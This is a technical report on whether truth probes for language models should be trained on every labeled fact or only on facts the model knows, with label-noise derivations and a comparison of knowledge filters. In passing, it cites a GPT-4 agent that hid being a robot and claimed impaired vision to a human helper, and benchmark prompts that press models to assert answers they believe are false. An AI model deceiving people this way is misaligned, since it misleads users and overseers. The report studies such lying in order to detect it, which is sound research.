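# Should truth probes be trained on every labeled fact or only on facts the model knows?

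## Truth probes and what their labels can stand for

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses the internal activity of a large language model to predict whether the statement the model is processing is true. Researchers build probes because a model's text is an unreliable guide to what the model has learned. A model can produce a falsehood because its training never supplied the fact, because it failed to use a fact it had learned, or because something in the prompt pushed it toward a wrong answer. A probe might tell these cases apart and flag a false sentence before a user relies on it.

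Training a truth probe requires examples labeled with the right answers, and those labels nearly always come from sources outside the model, such as an atlas, a table of chemical elements or an online database. The model has learned only some of the facts in these sources. Whether to train on every labeled fact or only on the facts the model knows depends on what the labels are supposed to stand for.

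### From a statement to a training example

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which turns the representation of every token into a new list of numbers, called activations. The two models studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) have 32 layers each, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token.

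*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) includes the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. To use this statement for a probe, the builder feeds it to the model, picks one layer and one token, and copies out the activations, which are the numbers the model computes there. Most builders pick the last token because information in these models flows only forward, so the activations over "The" cannot reflect a country that appears six words later. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested which positions matter. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, overwrote single activations with ones recorded when the sentence was about Toronto, and measured how far the model's verdict moved toward "TRUE". Apart from those over the city name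 and the very end of the prompt, the activations that mattered were over the end of the statement and its full stop.

The copied numbers and a 0 for "false" make one training example. "The city of Paris is in France" gives another, labeled 1 for "true". After about a thousand statements, the builder has a table in which each row holds one statement's 4,096 numbers and its label, and no longer uses the text.

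A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *h* · *θ* + *β*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *θ* the list of weights and *β* a constant. *θ* is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement lies. Researchers commonly find *θ* by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights in small steps until the probe's predicted probabilities come close to the labels. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It takes the final token's activations at one layer, subtracts their mean, fits the probe for 1,000 steps on 70% of the statements and tests it on the other 30%.

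The difference-in-means probe (also called mass-mean) needs no fitting. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark argue for it over logistic regression, which tilts *θ* when the sentences also vary in another feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. The tilt cancels the interference and helps logistic regression classify, but *θ* then no longer points along the truth direction. In their larger models, the two kinds of probe classified about equally well. When they shifted a 13-billion-parameter model's activations along each direction, the difference-in-means direction changed the model's true-or-false verdicts far more. At 70 billion parameters, this difference mostly disappeared.

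The 0 came from a map, and nobody checked what the model had learned about Bissau. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that a probe most directly learns to predict the label. Whether it also learns something about the model depends on whether the label matches anything inside the model.

### World, belief and output

A label can stand for whether a statement is actually true (a *world label*). It can also stand for whether the model takes the statement to be true, as far as its behavior or internals show. This report calls that *model belief*, without making any claim about minds. Or the label can stand for what the model would answer if asked. Five imaginary models, all given the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo", show how these three can differ.

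| What the model has learned and how it answers | World | Model belief | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Guinea-Bissau, answers accordingly | false | false | false |
| Learned Congo by mistake, answers accordingly | false | true | true |
| Learned Guinea-Bissau, but the prompt presses it to agree with "Congo" | false | false | true |
| Learned Congo by mistake, but the prompt presses it to deny "Congo" | false | true | false |
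| Learned nothing about Bissau and guesses | false | none | either |

The choice of target makes no difference for the first model, or for almost any model on a fact like Paris being in France.

The second model is sincerely wrong. Researchers can produce this case on purpose by finetuning a model on false facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to such models, and on multiple-choice statements the probes' scores favored the implanted falsehoods, as one would hope if the probes track belief. But the probes also favored the false facts to a considerable degree in the original model, before any implanting, so they may just transfer badly to the format of the statements.

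The third model has the right answer but gives a wrong one. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, creates this situation systematically. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes how the model first gets a neutral question, such as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and then a prompt in which the user's boss claims 1905 and the model must agree. Marks and Tegmark cite a less staged case from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which an agent built on GPT-4 wrote in its private notes that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told a human helper that it was a person with impaired vision.

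A model's output can also differ from its belief when nobody is pressuring it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked the model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model's probability of answering "BMW" was 0.76, against 0.01 for "Volvo". A linear probe on its activations nevertheless ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, though only narrowly in the case of "Volvo", which scored 0.080 against 0.065 for "BMW Group". When asked to judge proposed answers instead, the model gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.98. So "what the model would say" is ambiguous, because producing an answer and checking one can give different results.

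A probe can differ from a model's output for reasons other than a concealed belief. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that probes are more accurate than direct questions, and traced most of the advantage to calibration, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Probes also learn from many labeled examples that the model doesn't get when it is simply asked a question. After the model was finetuned to answer the questions, asking it directly beat the probe by 6.9% on one dataset and 4.0% on another, and lost by 1.7% on a third.

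The fourth model would give a correct answer that it believes is false, for instance by giving in to a user who happens to be right. In this unusual case, a lie detector should flag the answer but an error detector should not.

That leaves the model with no belief about Bissau. It can still produce an answer, and sometimes the answer will be right. Gekhman and colleagues point out that there are only about 200 capitals but billions of possible spouses, so some kinds of fact are much easier to guess than others. Bissau is easier still, since the country's name contains the city's.

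### Known or unknown, right or wrong

Gekhman and colleagues lay out the possibilities for a question and a candidate answer in four cells. Here they are with Bissau filled in.

| | The model knows where Bissau is | The model does not know where Bissau is |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: Guinea-Bissau | (A) known and correct | (C) unknown and correct |
| Candidate: Congo | (B) known and wrong | (D) unknown and wrong |

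World labels separate the rows but not the columns, so "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled 0 both for a model where it falls in cell B and for one where it falls in cell D. In cell B, the activations can reflect a conflict between the sentence and something the model has stored. In cell D, the model has stored nothing that conflicts with the sentence, so a probe that still fits the 0 must be using something other than a stored fact, such as how strange the name looks or how improbable the sentence is.

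The right-hand column can be large. In *HACK* (2025), models had six attempts at each question. They failed every attempt for about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and about 62% in Natural Questions, a dataset of queries people typed into Google. They were right on some attempts and wrong on others for fewer than 6% of questions, so at least by this test, most facts clearly belong in one column or the other. If someone turned Natural Questions into true and false statements and labeled them all by whether they are actually true, most of the probe's training set would come from cells C and D.

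The way the examples are made also determines which cells they fill. Many builders take the correct answer from a database and make up a wrong one, which spreads the examples over all four cells in proportions that depend on how much the model knows. Others let the model answer and mark its answers right or wrong. Since a model tends to be right where it knows and wrong where it doesn't, this method fills mostly A and D. Gekhman and colleagues warn that the probe may then learn to detect whether the model knows an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. They restricted their own training set to A and B, the facts the model knows, and call this approach knowledge-aware probing. As a working test, they counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

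They support their warning with an argument, and they write that they did not check whether the risks of the other methods arise in their setting. One working probe was enough for them to show that models hold knowledge they fail to express.

### How the 2023 papers handled it

Early truth probes used world labels and relied on easy facts. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five topics, they started from a table, such as one listing the chemical elements, and wrote a true sentence from a row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and a false one using the value from another row. For the sixth, general science, they had ChatGPT supply well-known facts and their opposites, which two people checked. Azaria and Mitchell required the statements to rest on information in the language model's training data, but their procedure has no step to test this.

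Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers, and they always tested it on a topic it had not trained on. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. With LLaMA2-7b, the classifier reached 92% on cities but only 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the language models' training data contained much more about cities and companies than about elements. That may well be right, but the classifier could equally have transferred badly from the other topics to chemistry. World labels alone can't show whether a probe failed to detect the model's knowledge or the model lacked that knowledge.

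Marks and Tegmark took more care to separate how a model represents truth from how much it knows. They restricted their main datasets to statements their models were "very likely to understand". For the city statements, they included only cities of more than 500,000 people in widely recognized countries and dropped any city that shared its name with another. This works as a rough knowledge filter, but it selects facts by how well known they are, without testing whether the model knows them.

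Choosing famous facts makes it likely that the model knows them, but it also makes it harder to find out what the probe has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth on simple datasets: "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online", and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that picked up any of these would score as well as one that picked up truth, and the more famous the facts, the more completely these properties overlap with truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" with their data.

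### What to do with the unknown facts

One position is to label every statement by whether it is true in the world and train on all of them. These labels are easy to produce, since a single table can yield thousands, and the same dataset works for every model. They also don't depend on the model's answers. Selecting only the facts a model gets right lets its output influence the training set, so the probe may partly reproduce the output it was meant to check.

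Others would keep only the facts the model knows. Tyagi and Heimersheim write that "A probe should detect a model property (e.g., dishonesty), not factual accuracy", and they drop every example the model answered incorrectly. The advantage is that each remaining label matches something the model has learned, so the world label and the model belief agree. But filtering shrinks the dataset, and the test of what the model knows can be wrong. Tyagi and Heimersheim call their threshold on the spam-detection task permissive because it admits emails on which the model is close to undecided.

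Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose keeping the unknown facts and giving them a third label. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's internal knowledge supports it above some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if both levels of support fall short. A probe with only two classes has to classify a statement about an unfamiliar city as true or false, and its score is hard to interpret. A score of 0.5 might mean that the model's knowledge favors neither answer, or that the probe doesn't work on that region of the activations. Training with the third label requires collecting examples of "neither", which can't be taken from an atlas.

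Whether to train a truth probe on every labeled fact or only on facts the model knows depends on what the probe is for. Someone studying how a model represents truth wants the labels to match what the model believes, so facts it doesn't know are noise, or perhaps a separate class.

Someone who wants to catch errors cares whether statements are true in the world. For this purpose, Azaria and Mitchell proposed that a system mark or delete statements its classifier judged false. Users will ask about obscure towns, so a probe that has been trained and evaluated only on known facts is untested on many of the statements it will have to judge. A signal that amounts to "this is a guess" is useful for those statements, even though it isn't a truth signal. The share of errors that come from ignorance varies. *HACK* found ignorance to be common, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026)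 reports a test on questions about scientists in which one model, listed as Claude-low, made 60.66% of its errors on items where it had answered both underlying factual questions correctly. Complete ignorance accounted for at most 5.50% of errors. An error detector therefore has to handle both cell D and models that fail to use what they know.

A lie is an answer that departs from what the model takes to be true, so detecting one requires looking at both the model's belief and its output. Tyagi and Heimersheim train their honesty probes on answers given under pressure, but only for questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. A model that gives 1905 for the Eiffel Tower because it has learned the wrong date is mistaken rather than lying, so an error detector should flag the answer but a lie detector should not.

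## Estimating how much noise unknown facts add

If a probe is meant to track what the model believes, unknown facts add noise to its training labels. The harm depends on how many of the facts the model knows and on where the activations for the unknown facts lie relative to the others.

Suppose half the statements in a dataset are true and half are false. The model knows a share *s* of the facts, and its beliefs match the labels on those. On the rest, suppose it guesses true or false equally often, regardless of the label. Half of those guesses match the labels by chance, so the model's beliefs disagree with (1 − *s*)/2 of all the labels. That is 15% of the labels when *s* is 0.7 and 39.5% when *s* is 0.21.

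*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) traces statistical research on such label noise to a 1966 paper by Lachenbruch. In the simplest case, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In class-dependent noise, one class has a larger share of wrong labels than the other. Unknown facts can produce either kind, and they affect a probe very differently.

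### Random noise and the difference-in-means probe

What follows is a derivation from stated assumptions, and no experiment on truth probes stands behind its numbers.

Let *d* be the average activation of known true statements minus that of known false statements, and let *m* be the midpoint of the two averages. Known true statements scatter around *m* + *d*/2 and known false ones around *m* − *d*/2. Assume that unknown statements scatter around *m*, whatever their label, and that all these groups have the same spread.

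The statements labeled true are a mixture of known and unknown ones, so their average is

*s* · (*m* + *d*/2) + (1 − *s*) · *m* = *m* + *s* · *d*/2

By the same arithmetic, the statements labeled false average *m* − *s* · *d*/2. A difference-in-means probe subtracts this from the average of the statements labeled true, which gives *s* · *d* in expectation. This vector points in the same direction as *d* but is only *s* times as long.

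A shorter arrow would do no harm by itself, because multiplying every score by 0.7 leaves the statements in the same order. The trouble is that the builder estimates the arrow from a limited sample, and the random error in that estimate doesn't shrink along with it. Let σ be the spread of a cloud in any one direction. The average of *n*/2 statements has an error variance of 2σ²/*n* in that direction, and the difference between two such averages has 4σ²/*n*. (Mixing in unknown facts also widens each labeled group, but only along *d* itself, so it doesn't tilt the probe.) The quality of the direction depends on the squared length of the arrow divided by the error variance:

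*s*²|*d*|² ÷ (4σ²/*n*) = *n* · *s*² · |*d*|²/4σ²

A clean dataset of *n*′ statements has *s* = 1, so its ratio is *n*′ · |*d*|²/4σ². This equals the ratio for *n* mixed statements when *n*′ = *n* · *s*², so the mixed statements are about as useful as *n* · *s*² clean ones. Removing the unknown facts leaves *n* · *s* clean statements, which is more by a factor of 1/*s*, provided that the filter makes no mistakes.

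How much this affects accuracy depends on how many clean examples the probe needs. The last two columns below assume 4,096 dimensions with equal spread in each, and a distance of 4σ between the centers of the known true and known false clouds. Then the squared cosine between the estimated and correct directions is about 1/(1 + 1,024/*n*′), and a perfect probe would classify 98% of known statements correctly.

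| Share known (*s*) | Labels that disagree with belief | Clean statements that 1,000 mixed ones are worth | Clean statements left after filtering | Accuracy on known facts, unfiltered | Accuracy on known facts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.5% | 902 | 950 | 91% | 92% |
| 0.70 | 15% | 490 | 700 | 87% | 90% |
| 0.44 | 28% | 194 | 440 | 79% | 86% |
| 0.21 | 39.5% | 44 | 210 | 66% | 80% |

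Filtering is hardly worth doing at 0.95, but at 0.21 it turns a probe that would otherwise do little better than guessing into a usable one. The accuracies are only illustrative, because real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others.

Using more data can work as well as filtering. An unfiltered set needs *n*/*s* statements to match a filtered set that started with *n*. At *s* = 0.21, that is about 4,760 statements instead of 1,000, which are easy to get from a large table but a lot of work to write by hand.

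Results on noisy labels support both steps of the derivation. In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove that when every label has the same chance ρ of being flipped, a classifier based on the difference between class averages is only rescaled, by the factor 1 − 2ρ. Setting ρ = (1 − *s*)/2 turns that factor into *s*. Their proof doesn't require unknown statements to lie midway between the true and false clouds, so the direction also survives if the model guesses each time and unknown statements land in either cloud at random. For the sample size, Cannings and colleagues analyzed a quite different method, which classifies a point by a vote among its nearest neighbors, and found that random noise multiplies the variance part of its error by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is again 1/*s*².

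The assumption that unknown facts fall in the middle may be wrong. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that a probe of the difference-in-means type placed "neither" statements inside the ranges it confidently classifies as true or false, instead of in a region of their own. If unknown facts fall evenly on the two sides, the estimate of *n* · *s*² still roughly holds. If they mostly fall on one side, the noise is no longer random.

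### Why logistic regression can memorize wrong labels

The difference-in-means probe counts every example equally, so a wrong label only cancels one right label. In logistic regression, each example changes the weights *θ* at each step in proportion to the gap between its label and the probability the probe currently predicts. If the weights all start at zero, every prediction is 0.5 and every example counts equally, so with balanced classes the first step is along the difference in means. After that, the examples the probe already fits have little effect, while the ones it gets wrong keep changing the weights, and many of these are mislabeled.

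With 1,000 statements and 4,096 activations each, a probe eventually fits the mislabeled examples too. A thousand vectors in a space that large are almost always linearly independent, so for any scores assigned to the statements, some *θ* produces them. A probe could therefore reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) finds that when regularization vanishes, a linear classifier can separate the data completely until the ratio of examples to dimensions passes a sharp threshold. A ratio of 1,000 to 4,096 is well below it, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show how many of the facts the model knows.

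Marks and Tegmark point out that on separable data, logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. A false statement labeled true lies deep among the other false ones, so it is likely to be one of those nearest examples and to help determine the boundary.

It isn't obvious how harmful this is. A classifier can sometimes fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on new data, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) studies this with randomly flipped labels, but its analysis requires the flipping probability to be below a small constant, and 15% or 40% may well be above that. *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) simulated 30 examples in 500 dimensions and found that exact fitting seemed to perform best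 when most of the variation lay in relatively few directions. Activations may well vary this way, which is somewhat reassuring.

More worryingly, Long and Servedio proved that on some datasets, any amount of random label noise reduces a whole family of linear classifiers, including logistic regression, to guessing. In their example, one far-out point has so much leverage that, when some of its copies are mislabeled, it moves the boundary across the other points. Memorization isn't the cause, because the example has only two dimensions and unlimited data. Building on this proof, van Rooyen and colleagues ran the example with a support vector machine, a linear classifier from the same family, and its average error was 15% at 10% noise and 42% at 40% noise. Their averaging classifier, which is the difference-in-means probe under another name, made no errors at either noise rate.

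That dataset was built to cause failures. On ordinary data, the averaging classifier can have the higher error when labels are clean. On one of the paper's real datasets, its error with clean labels was 19%, against 5% for the support vector machine. At 20% noise, its error was still 19%, while the support vector machine's had risen to 21%. On this dataset, the two errors cross between 10% and 20% noise, which corresponds to a known share between 0.8 and 0.6.

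Regularization lets a builder move between these two behaviors. The usual method, a ridge penalty, discourages large weights by adding λ|*θ*|² to the quantity that training minimizes. Small weights keep the predicted probabilities near 0.5, where all examples influence training about equally and no single mislabeled statement can shift the boundary much. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as λ grows, the direction found by logistic regression and related methods approaches the difference between the class averages. Stopping training after a few steps has a similar effect, for the reason given above about the first step.

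For two equally large Gaussian clouds, *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) reports an earlier finding that the best penalty strength λ is infinite for two common training objectives, which amounts to using the difference in means. For clouds of unequal size, the best λ is finite. On activations, an infinite penalty removes the tilt that logistic regression uses to cancel interference from other features. Marks and Tegmark add the same correction to their difference-in-means probe by multiplying its direction by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. They prove that for Gaussian clouds of equal shape and unlimited data, the result has the same direction as logistic regression. In practice, a builder would compare several values of λ on held-out statements. This works even if some labels are randomly flipped, because Cannings and colleagues show that the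 classifier with fewer errors on randomly flipped labels also has fewer errors on the correct ones.

Someone training a probe can also try to repair the labels. Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025), in *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, analyze a linear classifier that learns from noisy labels, relabels its own training data with its predictions, and trains again. They find that most of the gain comes from removing wrong labels, that the gain is largest for medium-sized datasets, and that too many rounds make the classifier worse. Their derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, though their simulations agree with it. Their experiments on real data used images. If a truth probe has picked up something other than truth in the first round, relabeling will reinforce it in the second.

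### When the noise falls on one class

There is a good argument against the convenient assumption that a model guesses evenly between true and false on facts it doesn't know. A model that knows nothing about Bissau still knows that there are about 200 countries, so any one country is unlikely to be the right one. A sensible model would therefore treat both "The city of Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau" and "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as probably false. It doesn't know that the dataset's builder made half of the statements true.

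A mistaken belief has the same effect. A model that has wrongly learned that Bissau is in Congo will reject both the true statement and a false one that puts the city in Peru. It will accept only the false statement that matches its mistake. In both cases, the mismatches occur mostly on statements that the atlas labels true.

To see the effect, move the unknown statements from *m* to the false cloud at *m* − *d*/2. The statements labeled false still average *m* − *d*/2. Those labeled true average

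*s* · (*m* + *d*/2) + (1 − *s*) · (*m* − *d*/2) = *m* − *d*/2 + *s* · *d*

The difference is *s* · *d*, just as before, so the direction is unchanged. But the halfway point between the two averages, where the threshold of a difference-in-means probe would normally be, moves toward the false cloud by (1 − *s*)/2 times the length of *d*. With the clouds 4σ apart and a perfect direction, a probe with the right threshold would classify 2% of known false statements as true. The shifted threshold raises this to 8% at *s* = 0.7 and 34% at *s* = 0.21.

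Extra data can't fix this. If the noise were random, a larger sample would bring the probe closer to the right answer, but here it only makes the probe converge on the wrong threshold.

The problem isn't peculiar to difference-in-means probes, as a formula from Cannings and colleagues shows. Let *η* be the probability, given the activations, that the model believes the statement, and *η̃* the probability that the label says "true". If ρ₁ is the share of wrong labels among the believed statements and ρ₀ the share among the disbelieved ones, then

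*η̃* = *η* · (1 − ρ₁) + (1 − *η*) · ρ₀

When both shares equal the same ρ below one half, *η̃* crosses 0.5 exactly where *η* does, so the best possible predictor of the noisy labels is also the best possible predictor of belief. If the model instead disbelieves everything unfamiliar, every statement it believes is a known true one, so ρ₁ is 0 and ρ₀ is (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). With these values, *η̃* reaches 0.5 when *η* is only *s*/2. The best possible predictor of the atlas labels would therefore call a statement true once the chance that the model believes it passed 35% for *s* = 0.7, or 10.5% for *s* = 0.21.

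The threshold is a single number, so a builder can reset it using a small set of statements the model clearly knows, even if the probe's direction was learned from the whole unfiltered dataset.

The direction itself tilts when unknown facts have a look of their own and occur more often under one label. Suppose that unfamiliar names shift the activations by some amount *u*, whatever the label. If the model knows the same share of the facts behind the true and the false statements, the shift cancels in the subtraction. If it knows a share *s*ₜ behind the true statements and *s*𝒻 behind the false ones, the probe's expected direction becomes

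(*s*ₜ + *s*𝒻)/2 · *d* + (*s*𝒻 − *s*ₜ) · *u*

With shares of 0.8 and 0.6, this is 0.7 · *d* − 0.2 · *u*. If *u* is perpendicular to *d* and the same length, the probe points 16 degrees away from the truth direction. If *u* is three times as long, the angle is 41 degrees. The probe then partly detects familiarity. As with the threshold, collecting more statements of the same kind doesn't help. Resetting the threshold doesn't correct the direction either, so the builder has to change the examples.

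Unequal class sizes cause problems even when the label noise is random. Cannings and colleagues simulated two classes, one with 90% of the examples and one with 10%, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. Only about 21% of the examples then labeled as the small class belong to it, compared with about 95% for the large class. They tested linear discriminant analysis, which is the same as Marks and Tegmark's covariance-corrected probe. Its boundary stays parallel to the correct one at any noise rate, but it is almost always in the wrong place, and more data does not remove the resulting error. When the classes are equal in size, the boundary is in the right place. A dataset with one true sentence and several false ones for each fact has unequal classes, so a probe trained on it is exposed to this error.

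### How large the known share is

The easiest way to estimate *s* is to ask the model the question behind each statement and count the correct greedy answers. Gekhman and colleagues did this with about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse is, which company made a product, which label a musician records for, and who wrote a book. They chose these four relations because the answers are hard to guess. Llama-3-8B got 22.1% right, Mistral-7B 18.8% and Gemma-2-9B 22.7%, an average of 21.2%. The 0.21 above is this average, so it describes models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on obscure facts. Larger models presumably know more.

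The six-attempt test in *HACK* gives higher figures on more ordinary questions. Based on its failure rates, *s* is at most about 0.70 on TriviaQA and 0.38 on Natural Questions.

Measured values of *s* are harder to find for the easiest material, such as capitals or large cities. Choosing famous cities, as Marks and Tegmark did, doesn't measure *s*. If *s* is above 0.95, as seems plausible for capitals and a large model, the table above suggests that a builder can skip the filter and lose almost nothing, as long as the few unknown facts don't all bias the probe in the same direction.

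A wrong greedy answer doesn't prove that the fact is unknown, however. Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and for about 44% of the questions at least one was correct. They acknowledge that with so many attempts, some of these must be lucky guesses. But for 9% of the questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is an extreme case of hidden knowledge, which is knowledge that a model's internals reveal better than its outputs.

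They also report that when the candidates always include a correct answer, the probe ranks one first 32% of the time on average. So for the same models and questions, *s* could be 0.21, 0.32 or 0.44, depending on the test. By the formula above, 1,000 unfiltered statements would be worth 44, 102 or 194 clean ones. Filtering looks worthwhile at any of these values, but keeping only the facts with a correct greedy answer probably discards some that the model knows.

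## Filtering statements by what the model knows

A knowledge filter keeps only the facts a model appears to know. It can err by letting through an unknown fact because the model guessed right (a *lucky pass*) or by dropping a fact the model knows. Builders can choose among five kinds of filter.

| Filter | What it looks at | Rule for keeping a fact | Model runs per fact | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
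| Fame | Population or another measure from outside the model | Above a cutoff | None | Keeps famous facts the model never learned |
| Open question | The model's greedy answer | Answer matches the reference | 1 | Drops known facts when the answer has another form |
| Yes/no question | The model's scores for "Yes" and "No" | The right word scores higher | 1 or 2 | Keeps lucky guesses |
| Repeated sampling | The share of correct answers over many attempts | Above a cutoff | 5 to 32, sometimes more | Mistakes a habitual guess for knowledge |
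| Ranking | Scores for right and wrong answers | Right answers outrank wrong ones | 1 per candidate answer | Keeps facts whose answer is common anyway |

### Fame as a stand-in for knowledge

The population cutoff in Marks and Tegmark's city dataset is a filter of the first kind. They also removed city-states from that dataset. For their Spanish vocabulary dataset, they started from a list of common words, and Marks, who speaks Spanish, then deleted by hand the words with several good translations.

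None of these steps involves running the model, so they take almost no compute and the model's output can't influence which facts remain. But the same list of cities is then used for a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, although the smaller one presumably knows fewer of them. Population also only loosely tracks how often a city appears in text. Venice, with about 250,000 inhabitants, would fail the cutoff, while many industrial cities that English-language texts rarely mention would pass.

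*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses fame to keep obscure subjects in its truth dataset rather than filter them out. It draws facts from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about people, places and things, and samples the subjects by fame decile because otherwise entities the model has seen would dominate the dataset. The same deciles could help set the cutoff for a fame filter. A builder could test directly whether the model knows 100 facts from each decile, then put the cutoff where the known share starts to fall.

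### Asking the model for the answer

The second filter turns each fact into a question ("Which country is Bissau in?") and compares the model's greedy answer with the reference. Gekhman and colleagues used it to select their probe's training questions. They told the model to reply with only the correct entity, or "None" if it couldn't answer, and added "But do try your best". A prompt that made it easier to decline would let fewer lucky guesses through, but it would also exclude some facts the model knows.

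A model rarely passes the filter by luck if there are many possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues list capitals, occupations, languages and the country a place is in as easy to guess, so the city statements common in truth-probe research are among the easier ones to guess. A model that has never encountered a town may still recognize its name as Polish and answer "Poland".

Matching the answer to the reference is often the bigger problem. The simplest rule, exact string matching, rejects "New York City" if the reference is "NYC". To measure how many correct answers this rule misses, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared exact matching with a judge. The judge is a second language model that follows a short checklist to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They labeled 1,080 answers by hand to estimate how often each method was right. On the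 spouse questions, 669 answers matched the reference exactly, but an estimated 2,757 others were also correct.

| Kind of fact | Correct answers found by exact matching | Correct answers found by the judge | Judge's "correct" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 18.6% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Spouse | 19.5% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Author | 35.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Record label | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |

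They note that the judge's 100% is probably slightly too high. The figures for exact matching probably overstate the loss for a greedy filter, because random sampling produces more unusual phrasings than greedy decoding.

Whether this loss matters depends on how many facts the builder has. Suppose a filter has no lucky passes but keeps only a share *r* of the facts the model knows. From *n* statements, it leaves *n* · *s* · *r* clean ones. By the earlier estimate for random noise, the unfiltered set is as useful as *n* · *s*² clean statements, so the filter helps only if *r* is greater than *s*. A careless string comparison can push *r* below *s*. With 1,000 statements, *s* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.2, filtering leaves 140 clean statements, while the unfiltered set is as useful as 490.

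Gekhman and colleagues still used exact string matching for their training questions, because they needed only 500 per relation and wanted to avoid running the judge on a large pool. That is reasonable with so many questions to draw from, but someone with 1,000 handwritten statements needs a judge, or at least a list of accepted alternative names.

Better answer matching can't recover facts that the model never outputs. Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and can miss the answer with the highest overall probability. When Gekhman and colleagues instead picked the most probable whole answer from 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 22.3%. With any settings, an open-question filter also drops cases of hidden knowledge in which their probe ranked the correct answer first but the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

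### Yes/no questions and lucky passes

A yes/no check is useful when a statement has no short answer to compare with a reference. Tyagi and Heimersheim used one to find out whether the model Gemma-2-9b recognized each email in their dataset as spam. They wrote a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples first, and ended it with the email and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" in one word. Then they read the model's logits, the raw scores for each possible next token before conversion to probabilities. Since "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, they took the highest logit among the spellings of each word:

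logit difference = max logit("Yes" spellings) − max logit("No" spellings)

They kept a spam email if the difference was above 0 and a legitimate one if it was below 0. They call this threshold permissive. At a difference of 0.1, the more likely word has only about 52% of the two words' combined probability, so the filter keeps emails for which the model barely favors the correct word. They suggest requiring the difference to exceed some margin δ in either direction but don't propose a value. With δ = 3, the more likely word would need about 95% of the combined probability.

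A builder could choose the margin δ by running the check on invented cities, which the model can't know anything about, and raising δ until few of them pass. This might set δ too low, since a model may answer less confidently about a name it has never seen than about one it half recognizes.

A threshold of 0 can also be in the wrong place. If a model tends to answer "Yes" whatever the statement, this threshold drops false statements even when the model ranks them below true ones. When Marks and Tegmark tested few-shot prompting to compare it with their probes, they moved the threshold until the model called half the statements true, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points. This works only if half the statements are true.

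Even a well-placed threshold lets many guesses through. If a model knows 700 of 1,000 facts, always passes the check on those, and guesses evenly on the other 300, one yes/no check lets through 150 unknown facts, which make up 17.6% of the 850 that remain. Requiring the right verdict on both the true and the false version of each fact lets through a quarter of the unknown facts, so they make up 75 of the 775 that remain, or 9.7%. An open question that the model guesses right 1% of the time lets through three.

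| Check | Unknown facts kept | Total kept | Unknown share | Clean statements the kept set is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 490 |
| One yes/no verdict | 150 | 850 | 17.6% | 576 |
| Both verdicts right | 75 | 775 | 9.7% | 632 |
| Open question, 1% guessed right | 3 | 703 | 0.4% | 697 |
| Perfect filter | 0 | 700 | 0% | 700 |

The last column applies the same estimate to the kept facts, with one statement per fact, and assumes that the lucky passes lie midway between the true and false clouds. The yes/no checks do much worse when the model knows less. At *s* = 0.21, 65% of the facts that pass a single verdict are unknown, compared with 48% of those that pass both verdicts and about 4% of those that pass the open question.

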